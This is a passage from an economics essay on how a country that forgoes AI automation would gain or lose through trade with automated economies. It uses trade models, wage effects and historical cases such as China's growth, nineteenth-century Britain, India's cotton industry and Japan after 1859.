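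Neither argument applies easily to AI. Schools limit how fast a country can produce engineers, but a company can run as many copies of a trained AI system as it has computers for. The argument about varieties applies better, but it requires home to have varieties that buyers want and that automated firms cannot closely imitate, which again depends on σ.

The term "immiserizing growth" originally described a country that loses from its own growth. In Bhagwati's (1958) *Immiserizing Growth*, the country's export prices fall so far as it expands that it ends up poorer despite producing more. Samuelson's case with σ = ½, where China loses from its own invention, is an example. The growing country's trading partners benefit from the low prices, so a restraining economy would gain if the automated economies grew this way. *Immiserizing Growth As Seen By Bhagwati, Samuelson, And Others* (2007) also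 applies the term to Samuelson's case where a partner's growth lowers home's income.

### How far income can fall

Home's index never drops below 50 in the table because a country that is free to stop trading cannot be worse off than it would be in autarky, at least in total and once it has adjusted. It can still end up much worse off than it is today.

Home can therefore lose at most its present gain from trade, which we can estimate with the λ formula. For the United States in 2000, Arkolakis and colleagues calculated this gain as 0.7 to 1.4 percent of real income, though it would be 7 percent if the trade elasticity θ were only 1. A country that spends 60 percent of its income on its own products could lose up to 16 percent at θ = 3 and up to 40 percent at θ = 1. These figures come from the simplest version of the formula, and a country that cannot run its power stations or hospitals without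 imports could lose far more than an average elasticity would suggest.

The possible gains have no such limit. A large and fairly self-sufficient economy can lose a few percent of its income at worst, and could in principle gain much more. Small countries that depend on exports face more risk.

The qualification "in total and once it has adjusted" leaves room for considerable hardship. A country that has imported its machines for thirty years has few people who know how to build them, so its income might fall for some time below the autarky level it would eventually reach. A total can also hide large losses for some people. Glick and Lozada (2025) object that the usual case for free trade treats the overall surplus as social welfare and assumes away the question of distribution.

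Samuelson wrote that if all countries became equally productive and stopped trading goods, humanity should welcome the result, even if the former leader lost somewhat. He had in mind a rich leader whose poorer partners were catching up. In the case of an economy that forgoes AI automation, the country that loses is also the one that has fallen behind, so this consolation is much weaker.

### Competition in other countries' markets

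Home may also compete with the automated economy for sales to other countries. Ruffin and Jones note that the usual benefit from a partner's uniform growth assumes only two countries. With more, home and the growing country might export the same things.

Suppose home sells food to a third country and buys minerals from it. The automated economy starts selling food there too, and the price of food in minerals falls by half. If home spends half its income on minerals and half on its own food, its real income falls by 29 percent. Nothing offsets this loss unless home also buys something that automation has made cheaper. A tariff would not help, because home has lost customers in a market it does not control. Filippucci and colleagues include this loss of competitiveness in their simulations of AI and trade.

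Other countries can also reduce home's loss. *The Global Welfare Impact of China* (di Giovanni, Levchenko and Zhang, 2014) shows that the effect on home depends on how the growing economy compares with all of home's suppliers together, so a partner can become more like home and still raise home's income.

The countries most exposed to this competition are those whose exports depend on cheap labour. AI Frontiers' *AI Could Undermine Emerging Economies* (2025) argues that automation could stop poor countries from using call centres, data entry and garment-making to enter world markets. It cites predictions that India could lose perhaps half a million outsourcing jobs in three years, and Bangladesh as much as 60 percent of its garment jobs in fifteen. These predictions do not measure how much national income would fall. Most of these countries have not chosen to forgo AI automation, but a country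 that did, and that relied on the same exports, would face the same competition.

### Which case full automation resembles

The same automation can help one non-adopter and hurt another. AI that does office work but not farm work raises *a*/*f* for a country that sells food and buys software. It can hurt a country that sells bookkeeping and buys food, because the progress is in the industry that country exports from. Robots that can harvest fruit would have the opposite effect, helping the country that buys food and hurting the one that sells it.

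Full automation, in which machines can do every task, is probably closest to the case of equal progress. Progress will not be exactly equal, since machines may improve faster at some tasks than others, and trade theory gives no reason to expect the differences to favour home. But automated economies could probably make nearly everything people make now. Home's products would then sell for roughly what it costs to make them by machine, and further growth abroad would not by itself make them scarcer.

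The exceptions are exports that more machines cannot supply. Minerals, farmland and famous coastlines are limited, and some buyers may pay extra for a rug or a cheese because people made it in a particular place. The growth-over-σ rule still applies to these exports, and it could apply to food too. If a shortage of good land limits foreign harvests more than a shortage of workers does, robots will raise factory output much faster than farm output, which puts home back in the favourable second row of the table. A restraining economy's prospects therefore depend heavily on whether labour is the main input to its exports.

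### What comparative advantage guarantees

A common answer to such worries is that every country has a comparative advantage in something. Bhagwati and colleagues gave this answer to the fear that all jobs would move to China and India because costs were lower there, which they thought came close to confusing absolute with comparative advantage. The answer is still correct when the competitor is a machine. If trading costs nothing and the automated economy's relative costs differ at all from the home economy's, both sides can gain from trade at some price.

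Having a comparative advantage does not guarantee a good price. AI Frontiers compares a garment worker who earns $3 a day with an American who earns $150. If an automated factory could do a day's worth of the poorer worker's sewing for $1, buyers would pay no more than $1 for the same work by hand. The worker could accept that or find another occupation. There may be a better use of the worker's time, but it could be low-paid work such as growing vegetables for the neighbours.

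Shipping losses can also eliminate the gains from trade. If shipping uses up part of the goods, home has to send more food than arrives, and the automated economy has to send more machines. When each crossing adds 10 percent to the amount that must be sent, the two countries' relative costs have to differ by a factor of at least 1.1 × 1.1, or 1.21, for trade to be worthwhile. In the example they start out differing by a factor of 10, so the losses hardly matter at first. But as foreign farms improve, trade stops at about 83 units of food an hour, well before the two countries become identical. It resumes only above 121 units, with home selling machines.

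Transaction costs that do not shrink with automation could end trade even if relative production costs never change. Suppose a home worker grows 8 units of food in an eight-hour day, which at first are worth 48 minutes of work in the automated economy. Any time foreigners spend arranging the purchase comes out of those 48 minutes. After productivity there rises tenfold in both industries, the same food is worth less than 5 minutes, and after another tenfold rise, 29 seconds. The trade can survive if AI systems negotiate the contract and check the quality, and become faster at the same rate as everything else, but not if a person has to spend ten minutes on it. A grain exporter can spread those ten minutes over a shipload of thousands of tonnes, but someone who sells a few hours of translation or bookkeeping at a time cannot.

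## Who gains and who loses inside the restraining economy

So far home has had only one kind of worker, so its people have gained or lost together. In a real country, cheap imports raise some incomes and lower others. Suppose home has two kinds of workers and makes two goods. A unit of office services, such as bookkeeping, takes 3 hours of skilled work and 1 hour of unskilled work. A garment takes 1 hour of skilled work and 3 hours of unskilled work. ("Skilled" is the economists' term for work that needs long formal education. Sewing well is also a skill.)

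The world price is 100 for a unit of services and 60 for a garment. With competition, each price just covers the wages that go into the good. If *s* is the hourly skilled wage and *u* the unskilled wage, then

$$3s+u=100 \qquad s+3u=60$$

which gives *s* = 30 and *u* = 10. Home has 40 hours of skilled work and 60 hours of unskilled work available, and it exports some garments to pay for extra services.

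Now AI takes over skilled work abroad, and the price of services falls to 80 while garments still cost 60. Solving the equations again gives a skilled wage of 22.5 and an unskilled wage of 12.5. Services are 20 percent cheaper, but the skilled wage is 25 percent lower, so skilled workers can buy less of both goods. Their wage falls by more than the price of services because that price must also cover unskilled wages, which have risen. This is the Stolper-Samuelson result that when a good becomes cheaper, the kind of labour it uses most heavily loses in real terms and the other kind gains.

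If people spend half their income on each good, home's total real income rises about 2 percent. Skilled workers lose 16 percent and unskilled workers gain 40 percent.

### Why forgoing AI does not protect wages

The two equations do not include the number of workers in the country, so any country that makes both goods by these methods and sells them at these prices must pay these wages. Economists call this factor-price equalisation.

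Suppose an AI system abroad does an hour of skilled work for 22.5. Foreign firms that pay their unskilled workers 12.5 can then sell services at 80 and garments at 60. Home's skilled workers end up earning 22.5, the same as the foreign AI costs, even though no firm at home uses AI. Allowing AI into home's offices would leave their wage unchanged, so at this stage the restraint does not protect them.

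The table shows how the home economy changes as AI abroad gets cheaper, assuming that skilled workers can take unskilled jobs. The last three columns show real wages and real income as a percentage of their starting values.

| Cost of an hour of AI work abroad | Price of services | Skilled wage at home | Unskilled wage at home | Real skilled wage | Real unskilled wage | Home's real income |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
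| No AI | 100 | 30 | 10 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 22.5 | 80 | 22.5 | 12.5 | 84 | 140 | 102 |
| 15 | 60 | 15 | 15 | 65 | 194 | 108 |
| 1.9 | 25 | 15 | 15 | 100 | 300 | 167 |

By the third row, educated workers no longer earn more than others. If services get any cheaper, home stops producing them and everyone makes garments at 15 an hour. Home's workers then no longer compete with AI, and further progress abroad only makes their purchases cheaper. Skilled workers are as well off as they were at the start once services cost a quarter of their original price. In the last row, workers abroad earn about 19 an hour making garments because they work with cheap AI, so home's workers now lose some income from its restraint.

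In reality, wages for the same work differ enormously between countries, because methods differ, transport is costly and many countries do not make the same goods. The model is a better guide to who gains and loses than to the exact wage. It also assumes that workers can change occupations immediately, for example from bookkeeping to sewing.

### Jobs that imports do not reach directly

The safest jobs are in nontraded services such as nursing, hairdressing, plumbing and building, because a country that forgoes automation will not use robots for them either. But bookkeepers who lose their jobs can retrain as carers or builders, and the added competition for this work holds down pay.

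Having local customers offers much less protection. *Burning the Bridge*, by Levy Yeyati (2026), considers an accounting firm that serves only local clients but hands the work to a foreign AI agent. The model has an export sector and a local service sector that can both use such agents, and a third sector whose work only people can do. Under the definition used here, a firm that hires an agent has automated, so a restraining country could forbid the practice. The country's accountants could still lose work if clients were able to order finished accounts from abroad.

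The restraining economy has to pay for foreign AI agents with exports. Suppose people spend 30 percent of their income on traded goods and 40 percent on local services, and local service firms start spending a quarter of their revenue on foreign agents. Imports then make up 40 percent of spending instead of 30, so the same exports support only three-quarters as much national income. Consumption may fall by less, because the agents also make local services cheaper.

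That calculation holds exports fixed, which happens in the model once wages are so low that people would rather stop working than accept less. The effect on price-adjusted output then depends on how much of the cost saving the foreign supplier keeps. Using Brazilian accounts as a reference, Levy Yeyati finds that using more agents in local services lowers this output if the supplier keeps more than about 15 percent of the saving, even if the agents cost almost nothing to run. For exporters the threshold is about 66 percent, because cheaper production lets them sell more abroad and earn the money to pay for the agents. On these figures, a country with many people out of work would lose less by keeping AI out of its local services than out of its export industries, and might even gain.

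### What happened to American workers after imports from China grew

The best evidence on how workers cope with cheaper imports comes from the growth of Chinese manufacturing. China's share of the world's manufactured exports rose from 3.1 percent in 1991 to 17.6 percent in 2015. People made most of these goods, but it hardly matters to an American furniture worker whether low-paid workers or robots made the competing furniture.

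Autor, Dorn and Hanson (2021), in *On the Persistence of the China Shock*, compared American commuting zones, the areas within which people travel to work, by how much their industries competed with Chinese imports. They estimate that import competition lowered the share of people working in manufacturing by 1.54 percentage points from 2000 to 2019, more than half of the total decline. About 86 percent of this loss showed up as lower overall employment. Few people moved away, apart from immigrants and Americans aged 25 to 39. The competition stopped intensifying around 2010, but the damage was still visible in 2019. Many economists had expected the losses to be small and widely spread, because furniture workers could move to other industries or regions.

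Comparing regions shows which did worse than others, but not whether any became poorer overall, because all of them gained from cheaper goods. The study therefore compared each area's estimated income loss with the national gain. If the average gain was about 0.2 percent, as trade models imply, the average resident was worse off in areas with 32.8 percent of the U.S. population. If the gain was much larger, as in an estimate that Chinese imports lowered consumer prices by 1.25 percent, that share falls to 6.3 percent.

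Autor, Dorn and colleagues (2025), in *Places versus people*, then followed individual workers through employment records. After 2010, the exposed areas gained more jobs outside manufacturing than they had lost in it, mostly in lower-paying fields such as retail, hospitality, schools and local medical services. The share of residents with a job still fell, because these areas kept more of their population. Most of the new jobs went to young people and immigrants entering work for the first time. By 2019, the original factory workers were almost as likely to have a job as similar workers elsewhere, but they had not fully recovered their lost earnings. They had also become less likely to take a job in another area. Workers who started on low pay had the most trouble reaching better-paid jobs.

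Other countries did better. As Autor and colleagues note, Germany and Switzerland lost fewer jobs because they sold much more to China, and Japanese regions that competed with Chinese imports gained jobs thanks to cheaper components and growing exports. A restraining economy could get similar relief if automated economies buy its products, or if its factories can use cheap parts from them.

AI could affect different people than Chinese import competition did. The American areas that suffered most from Chinese imports had few university graduates and depended on a narrow range of industries. AI that does office work would expose graduates in large cities to competition, and they may find it easier to change jobs. But Chinese competition stopped increasing after about two decades, partly because China had used up the easy gains from moving workers out of farming and state-owned firms. AI may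 keep improving for longer, and in more occupations at once, which would leave displaced workers with fewer jobs to move to.

### Two models with opposite results for poorer countries

Who gains and who loses also depends on which workers AI replaces. *Will the AI Revolution Cause a Great Divergence?* (Alonso, Berg and colleagues, 2020) models an advanced region and a developing one in which income per head is initially a fifteenth as high. "Robots" stand for all the new technology, including AI, and their productivity doubles. Both regions can use them, but firms in the advanced region use far more because replacing a worker there saves a higher wage. If 1 percent higher wages lead firms to use 3 percent more robots per worker, a region with ten times the wages uses a thousand times as many robots per worker.

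The advanced region gains much more from better robots than the developing region does. In the simplest version of the model, the developing region also becomes richer in the long run, but its output can fall for some years first. Robots earn such high returns in the advanced region that savings flow there to pay for them, leaving workers in the developing region with less equipment. Wages fall in both regions for a time, but they fall further and stay low longer in the developing region.

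Another version has two goods, and robots replace unskilled workers but make skilled workers more productive. In the developing region 2 percent of workers are skilled, compared with 30 percent in the advanced region, so the developing region specialises in the good that needs more unskilled labour. As robots take over unskilled work, the price of this good falls. If robots are close enough substitutes for workers, the developing region's output falls permanently. A developing country that refused robots would face the same outflow of savings and the same fall in export prices, without the gains from using some robots itself.

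A Heckscher-Ohlin analysis from 2026 reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. In Heckscher-Ohlin theory, countries trade because they have different proportions of skilled labour, unskilled labour and other resources, as in the garments example. In this analysis, AI is a perfect substitute for skilled workers but does not replace unskilled workers. As AI becomes abundant, skilled wages fall towards unskilled wages in both regions. The rich region has more skilled workers, who lose from this change, so average wages in the two regions converge.

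Incomes still diverge, because the money that used to go to skilled workers now goes to the owners of AI. The analysis assumes that the rich region owns 80 percent of AI and the poor region 20 percent. To stop the income gap from widening, the poor region would have to own about two-thirds, because most people live there and its share of the profits is divided among many more of them. Poor countries' actual share of AI capital is in the low single digits. Still, the poor region does not become poorer in absolute terms, because the skilled work it lacked becomes cheap.

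The two models give different results for absolute income mainly because they assume AI automates different work. A country loses when AI makes its exports cheaper and gains when AI makes its imports cheaper, and a poor country usually exports what unskilled workers produce and imports what skilled workers produce. Alonso and colleagues note that the price effect in their model would reverse if robots replaced skilled workers. The Heckscher-Ohlin analysis also leaves out investment, so savings cannot leave the poor region.

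For a rich country that forgoes automation and exports consulting, software and finance, AI that replaces skilled work abroad lowers the price of exports, while robots that sew and assemble lower the price of imports. AI may replace skilled work years before robots take over sewing and assembly. In that case, a poor country that exports garments would gain from cheaper office work at first, and its garment workers would face competition from robots later.

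### Land, minerals and energy sites

People who own something scarce can do well even when wages fall. Suppose a mine sells a tonne of ore for 100 and spends 80 on wages and equipment, which leaves its owner 20. If growing automated economies push the price up to 150 and costs stay the same, the owner receives 70, more than three times as much, without any automation at home.

China's growth gave raw-material producers a large boost of this sort. Autor and colleagues show that China's share of world imports of non-manufactured goods rose from 1.2 percent in 1991 to 15.7 percent in 2018. Automated economies would need metals for machines and a lot of electricity for computers, so countries with copper or good hydroelectric sites could see a similar boost.

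But scarcity can disappear. If robots make it cheap to mine poorer deposits elsewhere, the price of ore might fall to 60, and Home's mine, which still uses human miners and costs 80 a tonne to run, would close. New technology can also replace the resource, as clean energy may do to coal and oil. Owners are therefore safest when nobody can make more of what they own or find a good substitute for it, and when extracting it takes little labour.

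Open trade alone can make landowners worse off. Ricardo argued in 1815 that Britain's restrictions on grain imports kept landowners' incomes high at the expense of workers and factory owners by making food expensive. If robots lower the cost of food abroad, a restraining country that imports it freely will have cheaper food and lower farm rents. Land for housing is different because it cannot be imported and its price tends to rise with local incomes.

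A country that does not use AI could still earn money from it by hosting data centres at its energy sites. For the host country, a data centre that serves only foreign customers is mostly a way of exporting electricity. The host receives rent and payment for power, while the profits on chips and models go to their owners abroad. If many countries offer equally good sites, competition will keep the rent low however valuable the AI becomes.

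### Shares in foreign AI companies

A country that forgoes automation at home can still earn income from automation abroad. Its savers, or a public fund acting for them, can buy shares in foreign companies that make AI and robots, and the dividends then reach people whose work has not changed.

Suppose home earns 100 a year from work, and this stays constant because trade brings no gain. It also owns shares worth 25 in foreign automated firms. In Korinek and Suh's simulation, the source of the 18 percent growth rate used earlier, capital produces output worth half its value each year and a tenth of it wears out, so the net return is 40 percent. Home's shares therefore earn 10 a year. If home spends 5.5 of this and reinvests 4.5, the holding grows 18 percent a year, as fast as the automated economies do.

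With continuous compounding, as in the earlier table of growth rates, the holding is 90 times as large after 25 years. Home can then spend 90 times 5.5, or 495 a year, from its shares, on top of the 100 from work. Its total spending has risen from 105.5 to 595, more than fivefold, even though its workers produce no more than before.

The example depends heavily on a 40 percent return, which is far above normal. If AI firms compete fiercely, most of the benefit will go to their customers through low prices, and the shares will earn much less. The restraining economy would then have to rely on cheaper imports for its gains. If a few firms can charge high prices, imports will be more expensive but the shares will earn more. Owning shares therefore partly insures the restraining economy against the suppliers' market power, though a foreign government can tax the dividends or seize the shares.

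In the model by Alonso and colleagues, investing savings abroad temporarily reduces the developing region's output and wages. But those savings earn high returns, so in the long run the region consumes more than it produces. Closing the border to capital in the model prevents most of the temporary fall in output, but it also eliminates almost all of the long-run gain in consumption. Savers gain from an open border long before workers do, and workers without savings may receive none of the dividends. A public fund that pays everyone equally would spread the gain, but a country has to build it up before the returns arrive, which is hard for a poor one.

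### Taxing imports to protect workers

If importing AI-made goods exposes workers to automation, a country might tax those imports. *Robots, Trade, and Luddism* (Costinot and Werning, 2022) examines how high such a tax should be when a government also has an income tax. If the government could compensate each person who loses, the best tax on trade or robots would be zero. In practice, an income tax treats an accountant and an electrician alike if they earn the same. A tax on imports can narrow the gap between high and low wages before income tax applies, so the government can redistribute less through income tax and discourage work less.

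Their formula for the tax rate *t* adds up the effect across the wage distribution:

$$t=\int_0^1 \tau(z)\,\frac{x(z)}{V}\,\frac{\varepsilon_H}{\varepsilon_M+1}\,\frac{\delta\ln\omega(z)}{\delta\ln q}\,dz$$

Here *z* is a position in the wage distribution, τ is the income tax rate on an extra unit of earnings at that position, *x* is earnings there, and *V* is the value of the imports. The two ε terms measure how strongly people's hours of work respond to pay. The last fraction is how much, in percent, the wage gap between neighbouring positions widens when the quantity of imports, *q*, rises 1 percent. If imports lower all wages in the same proportion, the gaps do not change and the best tax is zero.

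For the United States, the best tax on trade is very small. Dizikes (2022), in *Should we tax robots?*, reports published estimates of 1 to 3.7 percent for a tax on robots and 0.03 to 0.11 percent for a tax on trade. Robots and Chinese imports changed relative wages by similar amounts, but Americans spent far more on the imports, so each dollar of imports had a smaller effect. The estimates rely on wage changes up to 2007, and imports of AI services could widen wage gaps much more per dollar. But even if the effect per dollar were ten times as large, the best trade tax would be only about 1 percent.

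Many poor countries have weak income taxes, which strengthens the case for taxing at the border. When Costinot and Werning hold the income tax fixed in a numerical example, the best policy on machines ranges from an 11 percent subsidy to a 126 percent tax, depending on how much the government values equality. But reforming the income tax brings much larger benefits than any of these taxes. They also find that the best tax on machines falls as the technology improves, because each additional machine then widens the wage gap less.

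In the garments example, full protection takes a 25 percent tariff when the foreign price of services falls to 80. The tariff brings the price at home back to 100 and the skilled wage back to 30. Even counting the tariff revenue, home's real income is 0.6 percent lower than with free trade. The tariff spares skilled workers a 16 percent loss, which some people may think justifies the lower income, but it also takes away the unskilled workers' gain.

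When the foreign price falls to 25, the same protection requires a 300 percent tariff and reduces home's real income by 34 percent. By then the tariff hardly helps the skilled workers. Under free trade they earn half their old wage, but prices have also halved on average, so they can buy as much as they could before AI.

The example assumes that a tariff restores jobs as easily as wages, but it may not. Autor and colleagues report that recent American tariffs on Chinese goods raised prices without increasing employment in the protected industries, and they know of no research that supports using tariffs to help workers whom imports have already displaced. The government would have to help these workers through spending instead, but the main American programme for people who lose their jobs to trade was far too small to reach most of them.

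## What happened to slower economies when Britain and China grew

In theory, a trading partner's growth can make a slower economy richer or poorer. The growth booms in Britain from the late eighteenth century and in China from the late twentieth give some idea of how large these effects have been.

### China from 1995 to 2007

Hsieh and Ossa (2016), in *A Global View of Productivity Growth in China*, asked how China's productivity growth from 1995 to 2007 would have affected incomes around the world if nothing else had changed. They estimated productivity growth in each Chinese manufacturing industry, mainly from a survey of factories. They fed these estimates into a trade model one year at a time, starting each year from the actual trade flows. The model includes China, 13 other large economies and the rest of the world as a single bloc.

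In the model, China's real income rises by 254 percent over the twelve years, to about three and a half times its starting level. Canada loses 0.23 percent, South Korea gains 0.23 percent, and the other countries fall in between. The effect on the United States rounds to zero. These results assume that firms can enter and leave industries freely. If the number of firms stays fixed, as it might in the short run, China gains 218 percent, and the effects elsewhere range from a loss of 0.02 percent to a gain of 0.08 percent.

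Hsieh and Ossa's estimates changed a good deal before publication. In February 2011, they put the average gain outside China at 0.48 percent, for a slightly longer period that began in 1992. In their September 2011 draft, the effects range from a 1.2 percent loss in Russia to a 3.6 percent gain in Asia outside Japan, but that draft leaves out nontraded goods and trade in parts and materials. Even in that draft, 97 percent of the worldwide gain stays in China. They later lowered the average gain outside China to 0.1 percent. They advise treating the published results as orders of magnitude.

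The effects are so small mainly because other countries bought little from China. Chinese imports made up only 1.3 percent of their spending on average in 2007, even after years of rapid growth. If the price of everything China sold them had halved and that share had stayed the same, their real income would have risen by 0.9 percent.

Rising Chinese wages also kept most of the productivity gain from reaching foreign buyers. Hsieh and Ossa illustrate this with an example in which China and the United States are the same size and each have two industries. When productivity rises 10 percent in one Chinese industry, or 5 percent on average across both, Chinese wages rise 4.3 percent relative to American wages. The average Chinese product therefore becomes only about 0.7 percent cheaper relative to American products. The example sets σ at 6, so buyers switch readily and a small price cut is enough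 to sell the extra output.

China's productivity growth did not favour the industries in which it already had an advantage, so there was little reason for its exports to become especially cheap. Hsieh and Ossa suspect that lower trade barriers did more than productivity growth to expand those exports. Their calculation leaves out the effect of lower barriers, so the surge in imports from China may have brought other countries larger gains than they calculated, along with the local job losses described earlier.

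The growth-over-σ rule gives a similar result. In the model, China's growth raises world real income by 7.9 percent. The average trade elasticity is 8.5, which corresponds to a σ of about 9.5, so the rule implies a gain of 0.8 percent for other countries if every good can cross borders. If traded goods make up 30 percent of what those countries use, the gain falls to about 0.2 percent, near the top of the published range. An elasticity of 8.5 is high compared with the estimates discussed earlier, but even with a σ of 2, the same calculation gives a gain of about 1.1 percent, which is still tiny compared with China's own gain.

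### Why catching up can help other countries

Samuelson feared that China would get better at making the goods rich countries export. di Giovanni and colleagues tested this by simulating two kinds of future Chinese growth and their effects on 74 other countries. In the balanced case, Chinese productivity rises 14 percent in every industry. In the unbalanced case, average productivity rises by the same amount, but China's weakest industries improve most, until every Chinese industry is equally far behind the world's best.

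Unbalanced growth in China, the kind Samuelson worried about, raises real consumption in the other countries by 0.42 percent on average, compared with 0.01 percent for balanced growth. The United States and most other rich countries also gain much more from unbalanced growth, even though it makes China more like them.

This is possible because a country buys from many suppliers. Suppose trade is free, wages are equal and each country has a technology score in two goods. Home scores 4 in machines and 1 in food, and a third country scores 1 in machines and 6 in food. Together they score 5 in machines and 7 in food, a machines-to-food ratio of about 0.7. Home is worst off if China's ratio is also 0.7, because China then adds nothing different to what home can already buy. If China's ratio rises from 1 to 2 and its average score stays the same, China moves closer to home's ratio of 4 but further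 from 0.7, and home gains.

In the data, China is strongest in industries where many other countries are also strong, such as clothing, and weakest in industries where few countries come near the frontier, such as computing machinery. If China improved at making computing machinery, it would supply the world with something scarce, whereas more productive clothing factories would mostly add to an already plentiful supply.

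The same study compares today's world with one in which China does not trade. Trade with China raises incomes in other countries by an average of 0.13 percent, but nine of the 75 countries in the study lose. Honduras loses the most, at 0.27 percent, followed by El Salvador at 0.21 percent. Malaysia gains the most apart from China itself, at 0.80 percent. The effects are small, but they confirm that a country can lose from a new competitor even when the average country gains.

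This result is only partly reassuring for AI. One automated economy that becomes good at producing scarce goods and services helps nearly everyone else. But if most suppliers of a country that forgoes automation automate in the same way, they become the average against which its exports compete.

### Export prices in the nineteenth century

Britain's industrial growth was much slower than China's, but it raised productivity far more for some goods than for others. Between the 1780s and 1840, new methods cut the real price of cotton cloth and yarn by three-quarters and that of iron by three-fifths, according to figures cited in *An Empirical Assessment of the Comparative Advantage Gains from Trade* (Bernhofen and Brown, 2005). Productivity in farming and mining rose less. This matches the favourable case in the machines-and-food example, where foreign factories improve faster than foreign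 farms.

Countries that sold food and raw materials got better prices. Williamson (2008), in *Globalization and the Great Divergence*, collected terms of trade for 23 countries outside the industrial core of north-western Europe and its overseas settlements. Excluding East Asia, the average rose by a factor of almost two and a half between the late 1790s and the late 1850s, or about 1.5 percent a year. Not all of this increase came from British productivity, because cheaper transport and lower tariffs also raised export prices and lowered import prices.

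Francis argues in *The Periphery's Terms of Trade in the Nineteenth Century* that the periphery's terms of trade rose more, for longer and in more countries than estimates usually show. Historians often use North Atlantic prices where local ones are missing, which hides how much falling trade costs narrowed the gap between the two.

This large improvement in prices probably raised incomes only modestly. Output per head in Asia grew just 0.1 percent a year from 1820 to 1870, according to the estimates Williamson uses. Output figures exclude the gain from better terms of trade, but a rough estimate is possible. If a country spent a tenth of its income on imports, a 2.5-fold improvement over sixty years would make it about 10 percent richer. British output per head grew 1.2 percent a year, which would slightly more than double it over sixty years.

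What a country bought and sold mattered as much as its location. China's terms of trade fell to a fifth of their 1796 level by 1821. Opium made up 30 to 50 percent of Chinese imports, and it became more expensive. Over the decades after 1821, the prices of the silk, cotton and tea that China exported fell by 60 to 79 percent from their 1780s levels. Cuba depended on sugar, and its terms of trade halved between 1826 and 1860.

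The boom eventually ended. High prices encouraged the industrial countries to find ways to use less of each raw material, their growth slowed, and tariffs rose again. In most poor regions the terms of trade peaked between 1860 and the 1890s. A country that forgoes AI automation and relies on exporting scarce minerals would face a similar risk.

Williamson argues that the boom also did lasting harm. Good export prices drew workers into plantations and mines, while cheap imported manufactures drove local producers out of business. If countries learn new methods through industry, this shift raises their income now but slows their growth later. He cites his study with Blattman and Hwang of 35 countries from 1870 to 1939, in which better terms of trade raised long-run growth in industrial countries but not in poor ones.

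Dependence on a few exports also made incomes unstable. In 1913, two products made up 70 percent of exports in the average poor country. Between 1820 and 1870, poor countries' terms of trade (the price of their exports relative to their imports) swung about three times as much as Britain's. Williamson estimates that steadier prices would have added 0.16 percentage points a year to growth in poor countries from 1870 to 1939, closing about a third of the gap with industrial countries.

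The argument about lost industry is weaker for the decades before 1870, when most of the price boom took place. Williamson infers the effect in those decades from later data, and the regional pattern does not fit the argument well. Southern and Eastern Europe had some of the strongest price booms, while China's terms of trade fell and India's barely changed. Yet Asia's incomes fell more relative to Western Europe's than Southern and Eastern Europe's did. Between 1775 and 1913, incomes fell from about 56 to 20 percent of the Western European level in Asia, and from 75 to 47 percent in Southern Europe.

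### India's cotton industry

India is the best-known case of a country that lost its industry to British machines. In the eighteenth century, its hand spinners and weavers sold cloth both at home and abroad. By the late nineteenth century, India exported mainly farm products and bought much of its cloth from Lancashire.

Williamson argues that price booms for raw materials explain little of this change. India's terms of trade were no better in 1890 than in 1800, so he attributes most of the decline to conditions within India. He cites expensive food as one such domestic condition in poor countries generally. Employers there had to pay higher wages, which made it harder for local manufacturers to compete.

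But flat terms of trade are consistent with serious damage from British mills, because India started out exporting the cloth that Britain learned to make more cheaply. A fall in the price of cloth first reduces what such a country earns from its exports. Later, once the country imports cloth, further falls reduce what it pays. Its terms of trade can end up where they began even though it has lost its cloth industry.

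Home also falls and then recovers in the machines-and-food example, but the example leaves out how long the switch to a new export takes and who bears the losses. Many Indian weavers lost their livelihood when cloth became cheap, and they could not count on living long enough to benefit from the lower prices.

### Japan after 1859

Japan offers a much cleaner measurement. For over two centuries, its rulers had limited foreign trade to small amounts with the Dutch and Chinese. Under pressure from American warships, Japan opened its ports in July 1859, and by 1866 its import tariffs were at most 5 percent. Imports per head grew about a hundredfold by the early 1870s, but Japan had barely begun to adopt Western production methods, and machinery made up only 0.7 percent of imports. For these few years, Japan traded freely with industrial economies while still using old methods, which is close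 to the position of an economy that forgoes AI automation but trades with automated ones.

Bernhofen and Brown asked how much extra income Japan would have needed in 1851 to 1853 to afford what it could have consumed with trade. Their method is to value later imports and exports at the prices that held before trade began. Suppose Japan exported silk that would have fetched 10 at the old prices, and received cloth that would have cost 25. The trade balances at world prices, but at the old Japanese prices it brings in 15 more than it sends out. Adding this up over all goods gives

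$$\text{gain as a share of income} \le \frac{p^a \cdot T}{\text{GDP}}$$

where *pᵃ* stands for the prices before trade and *T* for net imports, with exports counted as negative. The result is an upper limit because it assumes that Japan could move workers and land into silk and tea without the cost of producing them rising.

Bernhofen and Brown estimated Japan's gain from trade using trade records from 1868 to 1875, scaling the figures down slightly to account for economic growth since the early 1850s. The gain was about 0.22 gold ryō per person, when average income was between 2.4 and 4.1 ryō. They concluded that trade raised Japan's real income by at most 8 or 9 percent.

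Almost two-thirds of that came from woollen cloth and muskets, which Japan did not make or made only in outdated forms. The prices of these goods before 1859 are the least certain, because Bernhofen and Brown had to infer them from the few items that Dutch and Chinese ships had brought in. Still, the result suggests that new products can matter more to a non-adopter than cheaper versions of what it already makes. A country that forgoes AI automation might gain in the same way if it could import new medicines from automated economies.

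An earlier study by Huber put the gain as high as 65 percent. Huber looked at the wages of urban workers and included the late 1870s, when Western technology had begun to arrive, so the figure combines the effects of trade and of adopting that technology. Later research found that real wages rose modestly at best, and by one estimate the real wages of urban day labourers halved.

Japan's gain was modest even though its terms of trade rose by a factor of about 2.8 within six years of opening. This is partly because imports were a small share of spending. Under the rule for constant spending shares, an improvement of that size raises real income by 8 percent if imports take about 7.5 percent of spending. The gain came with a large adjustment. Imported cotton cloth and yarn pushed as much as a fifth of the labour force out of making cotton textiles, while silk production more than doubled within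 ten years.

### Mali and Britain

A slower economy can grow substantially over two centuries and still fall far behind. Rough estimates put British income per head at about 5 times Mali's in 1800 and about 25 times today, after adjusting for the cost of living. British income per head has risen more than tenfold since 1800, so if the gap widened fivefold, Mali's has at least doubled, growing by about a third of a percent a year.

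The first of these ratios is little more than an informed guess, though the direction of change is much more certain than its size. Our World in Data's *GDP per capita* warns that no official statistics fully cover the components of GDP in sub-Saharan Africa before 1950, and the figure for Mali in 1800 relies on estimates for West Africa more broadly.

Mali also adopted many foreign technologies, though late and often sparingly, so trade alone did not double its income. In *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?*, Comin and Mestieri (2017) measured how 25 major technologies spread through 139 countries over the last two centuries. On average, a technology reached a country 42 years after its invention. These delays have shrunk, especially in poor countries, but rich and poor countries now differ more in how intensively they use a technology once it arrives.

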